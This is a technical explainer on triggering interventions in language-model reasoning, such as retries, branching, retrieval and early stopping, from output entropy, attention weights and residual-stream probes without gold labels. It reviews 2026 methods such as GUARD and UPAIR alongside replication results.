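# Triggering interventions in language models from attention, output confidence and residual-stream probes, without gold labels

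## What a trigger is, and what "without gold labels" means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a hard problem, most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the steps and answer together are called a reasoning trace. Many traces end in a wrong answer. A developer can look up the right answer on a benchmark, but nobody has it in ordinary use, where only the thousands of numbers the model computes for each token are available. A trigger is a rule that starts an intervention, such as a second attempt or a search for documents, when a signal from that computation crosses a threshold.

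The signals come mainly from the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, the attention weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and an internal vector called the residual stream.

### One token's path through the model

As an example, we follow the last token, "is", of the prompt "The capital of France is" through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The notation comes from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

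The model first looks up the token's embedding, a list of *d* numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the small open models that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested, *d* is 2,048. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in that model. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the running total. For position *i* and layer *l*:

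$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

This running total is the residual stream. At layer 20 it holds the original embedding plus everything that twenty layers have added.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each consists of several heads, and for the token at position *i* a head gives every position *j*, up to and including *i* itself, a weight (with the layer index left out):

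$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

*W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are learned matrices, and *d<sub>h</sub>* is the width of the head. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, so the weights are positive and add up to one. A head at "is" might put 0.6 of its weight on "France" and spread the rest over the other positions. It then adds information from those positions, mixed in those proportions, to the residual stream at "is".

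After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose "Paris" gets 0.90, "Lyon" 0.06 and "a" 0.04. The top probability is 0.90, the margin between the two leading tokens is 0.84, and the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is about 0.39 nats. Three equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 1.10 nats. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

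In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) recorded all three signals in a single pass of Qwen3.5-9B. They took the residual vector at layer 17 and five summaries of the next-token distribution. For each attention head and every pair of text spans (question, answer, retrieved passage), they also measured how much attention weight flows between the spans and how concentrated it is.

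The signals need different amounts of work before anyone can set a threshold. Entropy is already a single number, and so is an attention weight once someone has chosen which head and span to look at. A residual vector is thousands of numbers with no obvious interpretation, and turning it into a score takes a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the products. The probe usually learns those weights from correctness labels. Access also differs, since some providers return token probabilities through an API, while reading attention weights and residual vectors generally requires access to the model's weights.

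### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger has a signal, a time at which the system reads it, a threshold and an action. Goel and colleagues write theirs as a formula. Their models work through chains of arithmetic in which the experimenters have planted a wrong intermediate result. At each step *k* of problem *i*, the trigger fires if

$$\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}\,\frac{a_k^{(i)} - \mu}{s} + b\right) \ge \tau$$

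where *a* is the residual vector (taken at the last token or averaged over all of them), *μ* and *s* rescale it, *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights and offset, σ squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1, and *τ* is the threshold. The system may intervene at most three times per trace.

The rule can accumulate evidence over several readings instead of acting on one. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026) took this approach in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* to detect when models rely on demographic stereotypes. Each reasoning step gets a score *b<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1, and the trigger fires when a running sum *S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S<sub>t−1</sub>* + *b<sub>t</sub>* − *k*) exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.5, scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 bring the sum to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the trigger fires at the third step. Kim and colleagues tested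 the same rule with two signals, which let them separate the quality of the signal from the quality of the timing. One signal, computed from output probabilities, measured how far the model preferred the stereotyped answer to "not enough information". Triggering on this signal raised accuracy on ambiguous questions in all six open models, but lowered it in five of the six on questions where the text settled the answer. The timing rule did not prevent this drop, because the stereotyped answer is sometimes correct on those questions and the signal did not measure correctness.

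The time at which the signal is read must be chosen with the same care. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) describes a model that solves puzzles and schedules by filling in masked cells. While most cells are still empty, failing and succeeding runs look alike, and near the end confidence can saturate. The trigger therefore reads confidence in a late phase of the run. Other systems read at the boundaries between reasoning steps, or once, at the answer. Thresholds are a weak point of the whole approach. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes simple threshold rules as sensitive to their settings, which leads to too much or too little extra reasoning.

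When a trigger fires, the simplest response is to retry. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, shows the model its earlier answer, tells it that its uncertainty was high and asks it to solve the problem afresh. A system can also branch, which means sampling several continuations from the current point and keeping one. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples branches when entropy rises sharply and chooses among them by how much each lowers entropy. A third option is to retrieve documents and answer again with them in the prompt. Liu and colleagues do this whenever the estimated probability of a correct answer falls below 0.6, for up to four rounds. A system can also steer the model by adding a vector to its activations as it generates.

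A system can also take the work away from the model, as in *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), where a small model hands over to a larger one. One of its triggers fires when the small model's token probabilities are suspiciously high, so a trigger can respond to high confidence as well as low. Another fires on repeated hesitation words such as "wait" and needs only the text. Finally, a system can stop the reasoning early and either take the answer it has or abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes the abstention threshold depend on the value of the fallback, so a good alternative justifies quitting sooner, for example when a human expert is on call.

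### Three senses of "without gold labels"

A gold label is the known correct answer to a problem, or a human or verified judgement that an answer is right or wrong. "Without gold labels" can mean that the trigger needs no label for the case it is applied to (gold-free at run time), that nobody used labels to choose the threshold, or that nobody used them to train the signal. The intended meaning is not always clear from the paper.

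Sun's trigger comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The model answers ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a professional-level exam benchmark, and retries if the entropy over the options exceeds 0.8 nats (the maximum is ln 10, about 2.30) or if the top option's probability is below 0.6. The trigger requires no training. Sun describes the thresholds as fixed in advance, but concedes that an initial trial guided them and that choosing thresholds after seeing results can make a method look better than it is. Any such bias looks small here, because the thresholds mostly affected how many questions were retried. Across 16 pairs of thresholds, the share retried ranged from 52.80% to 76.31%, while final accuracy stayed between 83.69% and 84.34%.

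Now suppose a developer takes the same entropy and picks the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers on a few hundred solved problems. The threshold now depends on labels, even though computing the entropy does not. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* does this with a confidence score. It marks failures on separate training runs, searches for the time window and threshold that detect them best, and freezes both before testing.

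A probe trained on labelled answers uses even more labels. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve 100 mathematics problems and marked each trace wrong if its answer differed from the reference. They used these marks both to fit a probe and to decide which layer to read. Liu and colleagues used labels to train their retrieval system's detector, select its components, convert its scores into probabilities, and set the 0.6 threshold. A larger model produced these labels by comparing answers with references, and human annotators agreed with it on 98% of a sample of 100.

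| Trigger | For the case at hand | In setting the threshold | In training the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, threshold fixed in advance | No labels | No labels, provided nobody looked at results first | No labels |
| Entropy, threshold tuned on solved problems | No labels | Labels | No labels |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | No labels | Usually labels | Labels |

Most published probe triggers belong in the bottom row because they are gold-free only at run time. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes training on final-answer correctness as the standard design, although methods for training probes without correctness labels exist. The probe from Goel and colleagues is a partial exception. It learns to recognise errors planted by a program, which also supplied the labels automatically. That works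 for generated arithmetic but would be much harder for, say, legal argument.

A deployed trigger must be gold-free at run time, or it cannot operate. The other two conditions determine how much preparation a new domain needs and how much the trigger depends on new problems resembling the old ones.

The opposite extreme is the oracle trigger, which uses the gold label to fire exactly on the failures. Some early results on self-correction depended on one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran such experiments with GPT-3.5, letting the model revise its answer up to twice. When they used the gold label to decide whether to stop, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, accuracy fell to 74.7%. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, accuracy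 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle but fell to 41.8% without it. Part of the oracle's gain on multiple choice may come from guessing, because even guesses raise accuracy when only wrong answers are retried.

An oracle trigger can't be deployed because it needs the correct answers, but it is the right yardstick because its gain is the most that any trigger could achieve with the same action. *Route, Don't Fix* (2026) uses an equivalent oracle to judge a gate that decides, for each question, whether to apply a correction to the model's decoding. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and was the gate's best case, the gate captured 55% of the oracle's gain with a 3-billion-parameter model, 47% at 8 billion and 15% at 14 billion.

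### Other ways to judge an answer without the answer key

A verifier reads the text and judges the work separately. It is usually another model, but sometimes the same model under a new prompt. Each check requires at least one more model call. Zhao and colleagues examined a system in which a large model scores each step of a small one from 0 to 9 and rejects anything below 7. On three questions that the small model could solve, the large model rejected between 50.1% and 80.9% of the steps in the small model's correct traces. It also rejected up to 63.7% of its own steps. With these checks, the pair ran 22% slower than the large model alone.

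Sampling methods have the model answer the same question many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning that the model may be wrong. The versions Liu and colleagues tested need ten extra answers per question. They work well on subjects the model knows, but fail when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Yuan and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 on correct traces and 4.55 on wrong ones, so a threshold would do little to separate them.

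Any of these scores could feed a trigger, and the black-box version of Kim and colleagues' system uses a judge model this way. Entropy, attention and probes are appealing because the numbers already exist by the time the model has produced its text.

### Measuring detection, and why a good score is not enough

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and fails on 20. A detector scores each attempt, with higher scores for attempts that are more likely to be wrong. The developer tries a strict threshold and a loose one.

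| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Correct answers flagged, of 80 | 10 | 32 |
| Recall (share of failures flagged) | 75% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (share of correct answers flagged) | 12.5% | 40% |
| Precision (share of flags that are failures) | 60% | 36% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score. With 20 failures and 80 successes, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, so if the failure scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

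Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common failures are. Suppose the same detector runs on 100 easier problems with only 4 failures. At the strict threshold it flags 3 of the failures and 12 of the 96 correct answers, so 12 of the 15 interventions are on answers that were already right. Precision drops from 60% to 20%, while AUROC stays the same.

A probe may also achieve a high AUROC on a different question from the one that matters. Goel and colleagues' probes detected a planted error in the context with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. The same probes did little better than chance at predicting which of those corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer, since models sometimes recover from a bad intermediate result.

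A trigger can detect errors accurately even when the action it triggers fails to fix them. On 200 held-out problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yuan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.67 for stated confidence. But when they triggered the retry with an oracle that identified every error, accuracy rose only from 60% to 61%. The model could not repair most of its errors, so a probe with a higher AUROC would not have solved the problem.

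Sometimes even a perfect trigger would help very little. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) found that a perfect choice between its two modes of answering would beat the better mode alone by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and recommends measuring that gap before building a confidence-based router. In Sun's experiment, selective retrying raised accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%, but retrying every question raised it to 84.35%. The retry itself accounts for the better answers, and the trigger was useful because it avoided 39% of the second attempts.

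For any of these triggers, it matters whether the signal tracks failure, whether it distinguishes one kind of failure from another, and whether acting on it improves the answers. The second of these is easy to overlook. Subhnil and colleagues separate problems beyond the model's ability, problems that another attempt would solve, and traces that one bad step makes unrecoverable. It makes sense to abstain or hand over in the first case, retry in the second, and go back to the point before the bad step in the third. A score that only marks the answer as probably wrong doesn't show which response is appropriate. Intervening produces a net gain only if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks correct ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses this balance as an exact identity.

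## Output confidence as a signal

A model's next-token distribution covers tens of thousands of tokens, and there are several ways to turn it into a single score.

### Five scores from one distribution

Suppose a model adding up a bill has written "Total cost:" and assigns the next token probabilities of 0.50 for "12", 0.30 for "7", 0.15 for "Wait" and 0.05 for "so". It then samples "7". Let *p(v)* be the probability of token *v*, *x* the sampled token, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> the two highest probabilities.

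| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted-token probability | *p(x)* | 0.30 |
| Surprisal | −ln *p(x)* | 1.20 nats |
| Entropy | −Σ *p(v)* ln *p(v)* | 1.14 nats |
| Top-two margin | *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> | 0.20 |

Probability and surprisal depend on which token the model drew. If it had drawn "12", they would be 0.50 and 0.69. Entropy and margin describe the whole distribution, so they are the same whichever token is drawn. To score a step or a whole trace, most systems average over tokens, which can hide a single uncertain token among hundreds of confident ones.

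Trial-answer confidence measures how sure the model is of an answer it has not yet given. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, interrupt the trace, append a fixed prompt such as "The final answer is", and let the model write its most probable answer, *a*, of *n* tokens. The score is the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities:

$$c_t = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(a_i \mid \text{question, trace so far, answer prompt}, a_{<i})\right)$$

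In the example, suppose the answer prompt rules out "Wait" and "so", which leaves "12" at 0.625 and "7" at 0.375. The model writes "12 dollars", with a probability of 0.98 for "dollars". The score is √(0.625 × 0.98), or about 0.78. The predictable word "dollars" raises the score well above the probability of "12", so it is safest to compare such scores between answers of similar form.

Researchers also use "entropy" for the spread of final answers. They sample several continuations from the same point, extract the answer from each and compute the entropy of those answers. If five continuations end in 12, 12, 12, 7 and 14, the answer entropy is 0.95 nats. Answer entropy ignores differences in wording, and findings about it may not hold for token entropy.

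### Low confidence as a warning

Triggers built on these scores usually assume that a model is about to make a mistake where it is unsure. An early example is FLARE, a retrieval system from 2023 that drafts the next sentence and checks the probability of each token. If any probability falls below a threshold, FLARE uses the draft to search for documents and rewrites the sentence using them.

Hosseini and colleagues checked the assumption on 480 long reasoning traces that Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They computed trial-answer confidence just before every "Wait" and grouped these points by confidence into bins of about 1,700. Trial answers in the more confident bins were more often correct, and even more often matched the model's final answer. The average benefit of continued reasoning shrank as confidence rose. Even so, the model typically wrote another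 1,766 tokens after first reaching a confidence of 0.95.

That is a relationship between averages, and acting on it can still lower accuracy. DEER, an earlier method, stops the reasoning once confidence is high. When Hosseini and colleagues ran it with Nemotron on five benchmarks, it halved the output, but average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 48.7%. Nearly all of the loss came from coding. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.4%, perhaps because prompting for an answer works better when the answer is a number than when it is a program. DEER did much better when Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reran it in *UPAIR*. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench and rose slightly on three of four other benchmarks. Both teams ran DEER to compare it with their own method, and the large gap between their results suggests that implementation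 details matter a great deal.

The assumption also has two well-known exceptions. The first is that high entropy can accompany useful exploration, when the model has several possible ways to continue. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) cites earlier work in which about a fifth of reasoning tokens had high entropy, most of them connectives such as "wait" and "thus". In that work, reinforcement learning on those tokens alone worked as well as training on all tokens. A trigger that fires at every high-entropy token would often interrupt productive reasoning.

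Entropy can be low when the model is wrong. Suppose the right total in the example is 12, and a faulty step moves the model from 62.5% on "12" to 95% on "7". The probability of the right answer drops from 0.625 to 0.05, but the entropy over the two answers also drops, from 0.66 to 0.20 nats, so a low-confidence trigger would not fire.

### GUARD: branching at entropy spikes

GUARD, the system from *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, accounts for ordinary uncertainty by comparing each trace with its own past. Its design is based on a study of where traces fail, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to competition problems and Gemini 3 Pro marked each segment as valid or invalid, with human checks. More than 85% of the moves from a valid to an invalid segment came in the first 30% of the trace. Average token entropy jumped at those moves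 and stayed higher in invalid segments. When the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid segment, at least one reached the right answer in just over 20% of failed traces.

The resulting procedure needs no labels and no training:

1. At the first token after a step boundary, usually a blank line, GUARD compares the token's entropy with all earlier entropies in the same trace. It fires if the new value is above the 90th percentile.
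2. It generates three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One simply carries on, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy and discards the others.
4. Once 80% of the 10,000-token budget is gone, branching ends. The next time the model tries to write "Wait", GUARD substitutes the marker that closes the reasoning.

Average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 45.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 51.3% to 59.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.8% to 71.3% with QwQ-32B. Final traces were 11–14% longer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training for long reasoning, rose from 19.6% to 26.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are small, so the rise from 53.3% to 76.7% on AIME 2024 with QwQ-32B amounts to seven more problems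 out of 30.

It is hard to tell how much of this the entropy trigger contributes. Without the late-stage rule, which uses a word and a token count but not entropy, the 7-billion-parameter system's accuracy fell to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the model with no intervention. Removing any one of the three branches lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, so the branching matters too, but isolating the value of its timing would require a run that branched at random boundaries. The selection step relies on the original assumption again, so if one of the three continuations is confidently wrong, GUARD will tend to prefer it.

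### UPAIR: uncertainty against progress

GUARD does not resolve whether an uncertain model is exploring or stuck. To address this, Yan and colleagues' system, UPAIR, takes two measurements at each blank line.

For uncertainty, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the trace so far and assigns probabilities to the candidate answers. UPAIR computes the entropy of those probabilities, so the uncertainty strictly belongs to the smaller model. For progress, UPAIR looks at the reasoning model's hidden states, meaning the residual-stream vectors, in the last quarter of its layers:

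$$\Phi_t = G_t + \lambda\,|I_t - 2I_{t-1} + I_{t-2}|$$

*G<sub>t</sub>* is the angle between the average hidden states after this step and the previous one. *I<sub>t</sub>* measures how indirect the average vector's path is from layer to layer, and the second term measures sudden changes in that path. When Φ stays near zero, the internal state has stopped changing.

| | Φ still moving | Φ near zero |
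|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty high | Healthy: continue | Stagnant: switch strategy |
| Uncertainty low | No diagnosis: continue | Ready: stop, after two checks |

Uncertainty counts as high when it stays above its opening-step average for two consecutive steps, and as low when it stays below 5% of its maximum. Φ must also stay below 0.01 during the same two steps. UPAIR switches strategy by either inserting a neutral request to review the work or changing the probabilities of reflection words such as "wait". It stops only if the model has closed its reasoning section and the smaller model's top answer has remained stable.

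Yan and colleagues tested UPAIR with Qwen3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model and QwQ-32B, each on three mathematics sets, graduate-level science questions and LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by 1.2 to 16.7 points, while the number of generated tokens fell by between 3% and 30%. The largest gain came with QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. To isolate the effect of timing, they also compared UPAIR there with CyclicReflex, an existing method that makes the same change to reflection words on a fixed schedule, with no diagnosis. CyclicReflex corrected two of the model's wrong answers but made five right ones wrong, which lowered the score from 15 to 12 out of 30. UPAIR corrected five wrong answers and kept all the right ones. The sample is only 30 problems, but the comparison tests the trigger more cleanly than most because both methods take the same action.

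The second reading also made the flags more precise. With the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, where half of all traces fail, 73% of traces flagged for high uncertainty alone were wrong, compared with 92% of those flagged as stagnant.

The overall detection rate is less clear, because Yan and colleagues report two different sets of rates for the same smaller model. The stagnant diagnosis flags 64.3% of wrong traces and 5.4% of correct ones in the first set, and 82.1% and 32.9% in the second. If 40 of 100 traces are wrong, the diagnosis would flag about 26 wrong traces and 3 correct ones at the first rates, and about 33 and 20 at the second. The thresholds may also be partly fitted to the benchmarks. On MATH-500 with QwQ-32B, no alternative value that Yan and colleagues tried beat the default, and some scored up to 1.4 points lower, compared with UPAIR's total gain there of 2.2 points.

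The progress measure Φ may also have a simpler explanation, because it could partly be measuring trace length. Each hidden state is an average over all the text so far, so a new step moves it less and less as the trace grows, and the GUARD study found that failed traces tend to be long.

### A preregistered test

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tested one version of the assumption more strictly, registering the hypotheses and criteria before the main runs. Cochran was testing a finding that Zhao published earlier in 2026, in a different paper from *TrigReason*. A model writes one solution and, at each step boundary, also produces five short continuations. The entropy at that point is calculated from their answers. Zhao reported that solutions whose entropy never rises are more often correct, while the total fall in entropy from first step to last is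 unrelated to correctness. The second claim was based on 300 problems and one model.

Cochran ran four models on the complete test sets of GSM8K (1,319 school problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder ones). In the table below, the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between solutions whose entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats and the rest. The correlation is between the total fall in entropy and correctness.

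| Model | Accuracy gap, GSM8K | Accuracy gap, MATH-500 | Correlation, GSM8K | Correlation, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.6 points | +27.5 points | −0.02 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | +20.7 points | +7.5 points | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +21.9 points | +21.9 points | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | +48.9 points | +10.0 points | +0.46 | +0.38 |

The first claim held for the three standard models. The second held under Zhao's original conditions (Qwen on GSM8K) and for Mistral on GSM8K, but failed in the other six cases.

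The accuracy gaps mean little for the DeepSeek model, the only one trained for long reasoning, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K solutions and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 solutions had no rise in entropy. A longer trace has more chances for entropy to rise. Counting the rises worked better, and predicted correctness in all eight cases. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.8% with no rises, 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more.

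Among solutions with at least one rise, the size of the largest was at most weakly related to correctness (the strongest correlation was −0.14). GUARD also triggers on large jumps, but it measures them in token entropy, so this result raises doubt about its trigger but does not show that it fails.

Entropy at the last step alone, a simpler score, also had a higher AUROC than the yes-or-no rule in all eight cases. Part of that advantage is circular, because Cochran took the majority of the last five continuations as the model's answer, and low entropy means that those same five agree. In a follow-up run with Qwen on MATH-500, grading the original solution instead lowered the AUROC of last-step entropy from 0.772 to 0.698. The count of rises scored 0.660. A trigger that fires once, at the answer, therefore gains little from entropy at earlier steps. A trigger that must act sooner can't use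 the last step, so the running count is the better-supported choice.

A trigger can miss steps if it splits solutions at blank lines, as UPAIR does and GUARD mostly does. Cochran's software split them the same way, but Mistral often put each step on a new line, as the prompt had asked, with no blank line between steps. As a result, 14% of Mistral's GSM8K solutions were dropped for having too few steps.

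### When falling entropy means a better answer

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask why a model's uncertainty should track correctness at all, given that the model computes it without access to the right answer. They prove that a fall in entropy does not by itself imply progress, as in the bill example, and then state what has to be true in addition. Let δ<sub>k</sub> be the fall in answer entropy at step *k*, and let Δ*<sub>k</sub> be the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer. The assumption is that

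$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^*_k \mid \delta_k > 0\right] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

In words, steps that make the model more certain also make the right answer more probable on average. Single steps may still mislead.

Ordinary pretraining gives no particular reason to expect this, because it rewards predictable text whether or not the text is right. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers do give a reason. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues looked for the effect in sixteen open models by measuring the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer along each trace. A positive value means that certainty and correctness rise together. On GSM8K, the correlation rose after instruction tuning from −0.32 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and from −0.30 to 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was already 0.78 before tuning.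 These figures are indirect support, because the researchers did not test the assumption itself, which would require estimates at every step.

On MATH, whose problems are harder, the relation weakened or reversed for many models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute this to problems beyond the models' ability, which is plausible for the small ones. It is a strange explanation for their distilled DeepSeek model, whose correlation fell from 0.80 on GSM8K to −0.77 on MATH, because a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size solved 87.5% of MATH-500 without help in the GUARD experiments. A limit on output length could be involved. Cochran found that a 600-token limit cut off so many of the distilled model's solutions that it scored 34% on GSM8K. Whatever the cause, a positive correlation on easy problems did not guarantee one on harder problems for the same model. Checking the correlation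 requires correct answers, so a developer who wants to rely on falling entropy in a new domain needs at least a small labelled set, even if the trigger itself uses no labels.

### What the uncertainty is about

Token entropy also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. At "Total cost:", the model is unsure whether to write a number or a connective, which connective to use, and which number. Papamichalis and Ruane separate these exactly. They choose a set of scaffold tokens, meaning connectives and formatting, and write *s* for the total probability of that set. Then

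$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H^{\text{content}}$$

where *H<sub>b</sub>*(*s*) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content. In the example *s* is 0.20, and the three terms are 0.50, 0.11 and 0.53 nats. More than half of the 1.14 nats has nothing to do with whether the total is 12 or 7.

Real models show the same mixture. When a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model wrote its own GSM8K solutions, content accounted for 62% of its average entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane selected the most uncertain fifth of positions by total entropy, then by content entropy alone, and the two selections shared only 57% of their positions. The problem is likely to be worst at the start of a step, where GUARD takes its reading. A connective is often a natural choice there, so total entropy can be high even when there is little uncertainty about the content that follows.

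Ignoring connectives would be too crude, however, because in the same distilled model the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. The choice between "Wait" and "so" therefore partly determines the direction of the reasoning.

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether these scores identify the tokens that matter, but not whether they detect failures. They deleted half of each trace, gave the rest back to the model and asked for the answer. Keeping the tokens with the highest surprisal gave 20.2% accuracy on GSM8K, and scoring content alone raised that to 52.0%. However, many of the shortened traces still explicitly stated the final answer. With those restatements removed, the content score gave 12.0% accuracy, while keeping a randomly placed unbroken block of the same length gave 40.5%. No token-level score beat such a block in any comparison with the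 restatements removed. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

### Reasoning or fluency

Confidence could also track how smoothly a text reads more than whether each step follows from the last. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by hiding the earlier steps from the scorer. Three models each wrote ten solutions to every question in five benchmarks, and the researchers used a confidence score to choose one of the ten. They then recomputed the scores with only the question as context for each step, and again with the question hidden too. If confidence reflected the chain of reasoning, the choices should have become much worse.

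In Kim and Kim's results table, average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.0% and then 49.4% for Qwen3-8B, fell from 32.0% to 29.7% and then 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed near 32% for Phi-3.5-mini. Their text gives different figures, including a gain of 0.75 points for Qwen and a loss of 6.9 for Phi, so the exact sizes of the changes are in doubt. Shuffling the steps before scoring also did little harm on most benchmarks.

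The experiment doesn't fully support Kim and Kim's conclusion that confidence mainly captures fluency. On MATH-500, Qwen's accuracy was about 95% whichever version of the score was used to choose among its candidates. This suggests that nearly all the candidates were right, so choosing badly would have made little difference to accuracy. The GSM8K results also look unsound, because Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30%, against 79% in Cochran's runs. That gap points to a fault in how the answers were generated or graded.

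On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where choosing well did matter, Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.5% with the earlier steps hidden, and to 42.9% with the question hidden as well. It fell to 32.8% when a half-billion-parameter model computed the scores. Confidence on those questions evidently depended on more than the wording of individual steps.

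## Attention weights as a signal

A model can be confident and wrong because it relies on the wrong context, such as its own earlier mistake instead of the figures in the question. Output confidence does not directly show this. Attention weights show which earlier tokens each head draws on, so several detectors use them to check whether the model is still attending to the relevant tokens.

### Attention mass and attention entropy

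Take the bill from the previous section and suppose it is for 3 pens at 4 dollars each. The model has written "Total cost:", and one head at the colon spreads its attention like this:

| Token | Start marker | "3" | "pens" | "4" | "Total" | "cost" | ":" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | none | question | question | question | generated | generated | generated |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

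Attention mass is the total weight that one span of text puts on another. For a reading span *A* and a source span *B*, in head *h* of layer *l*:

$$M^{l,h}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} a^{l,h}_{i,j}$$

Here *A* is the colon alone, so the mass is 0.28 on the question and 0.12 on the generated text.

The start marker receives a weight of 0.60 although it carries no information about pens. In many models the first token receives a large weight like this whatever the text is about. A head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and the surplus tends to go to the first token, which every later position can attend to. The usual correction is therefore to exclude that token and rescale the rest, which gives 0.70 for the question and 0.30 for the generated text. Without this correction, a rise in the marker's weight from 0.60 to 0.80 would halve the weight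 on the question, even if the head divided the remaining weight as before.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention within a span. It is −Σ *a* ln *a*, where each *a* is a token's weight after the span's weights are rescaled to add up to one. The question's rescaled weights are 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43, so its entropy is 1.00 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. If the original weights had been 0.26 on "4" and 0.01 on each of the other two tokens, the mass would still be 0.28, but the entropy would be 0.31.

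These numbers describe one head at one token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 784 heads, so a detector must choose a few, average them or train a classifier on them all. Averaging is the simplest option, but it can hide a signal that appears in only one head.

### Two early detectors

Attention-based triggers rely on the assumption that the tokens a model attends to indicate whether it is using the right information. In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined this with factual questions, treating each question as a set of constraints on the answer. In a request for a film by a certain director from a certain year, the constraint tokens are the director's name and the year. The Llama 2 models they studied were more often right when they attended more to these tokens, and a linear classifier trained on the attention values could predict factual errors.

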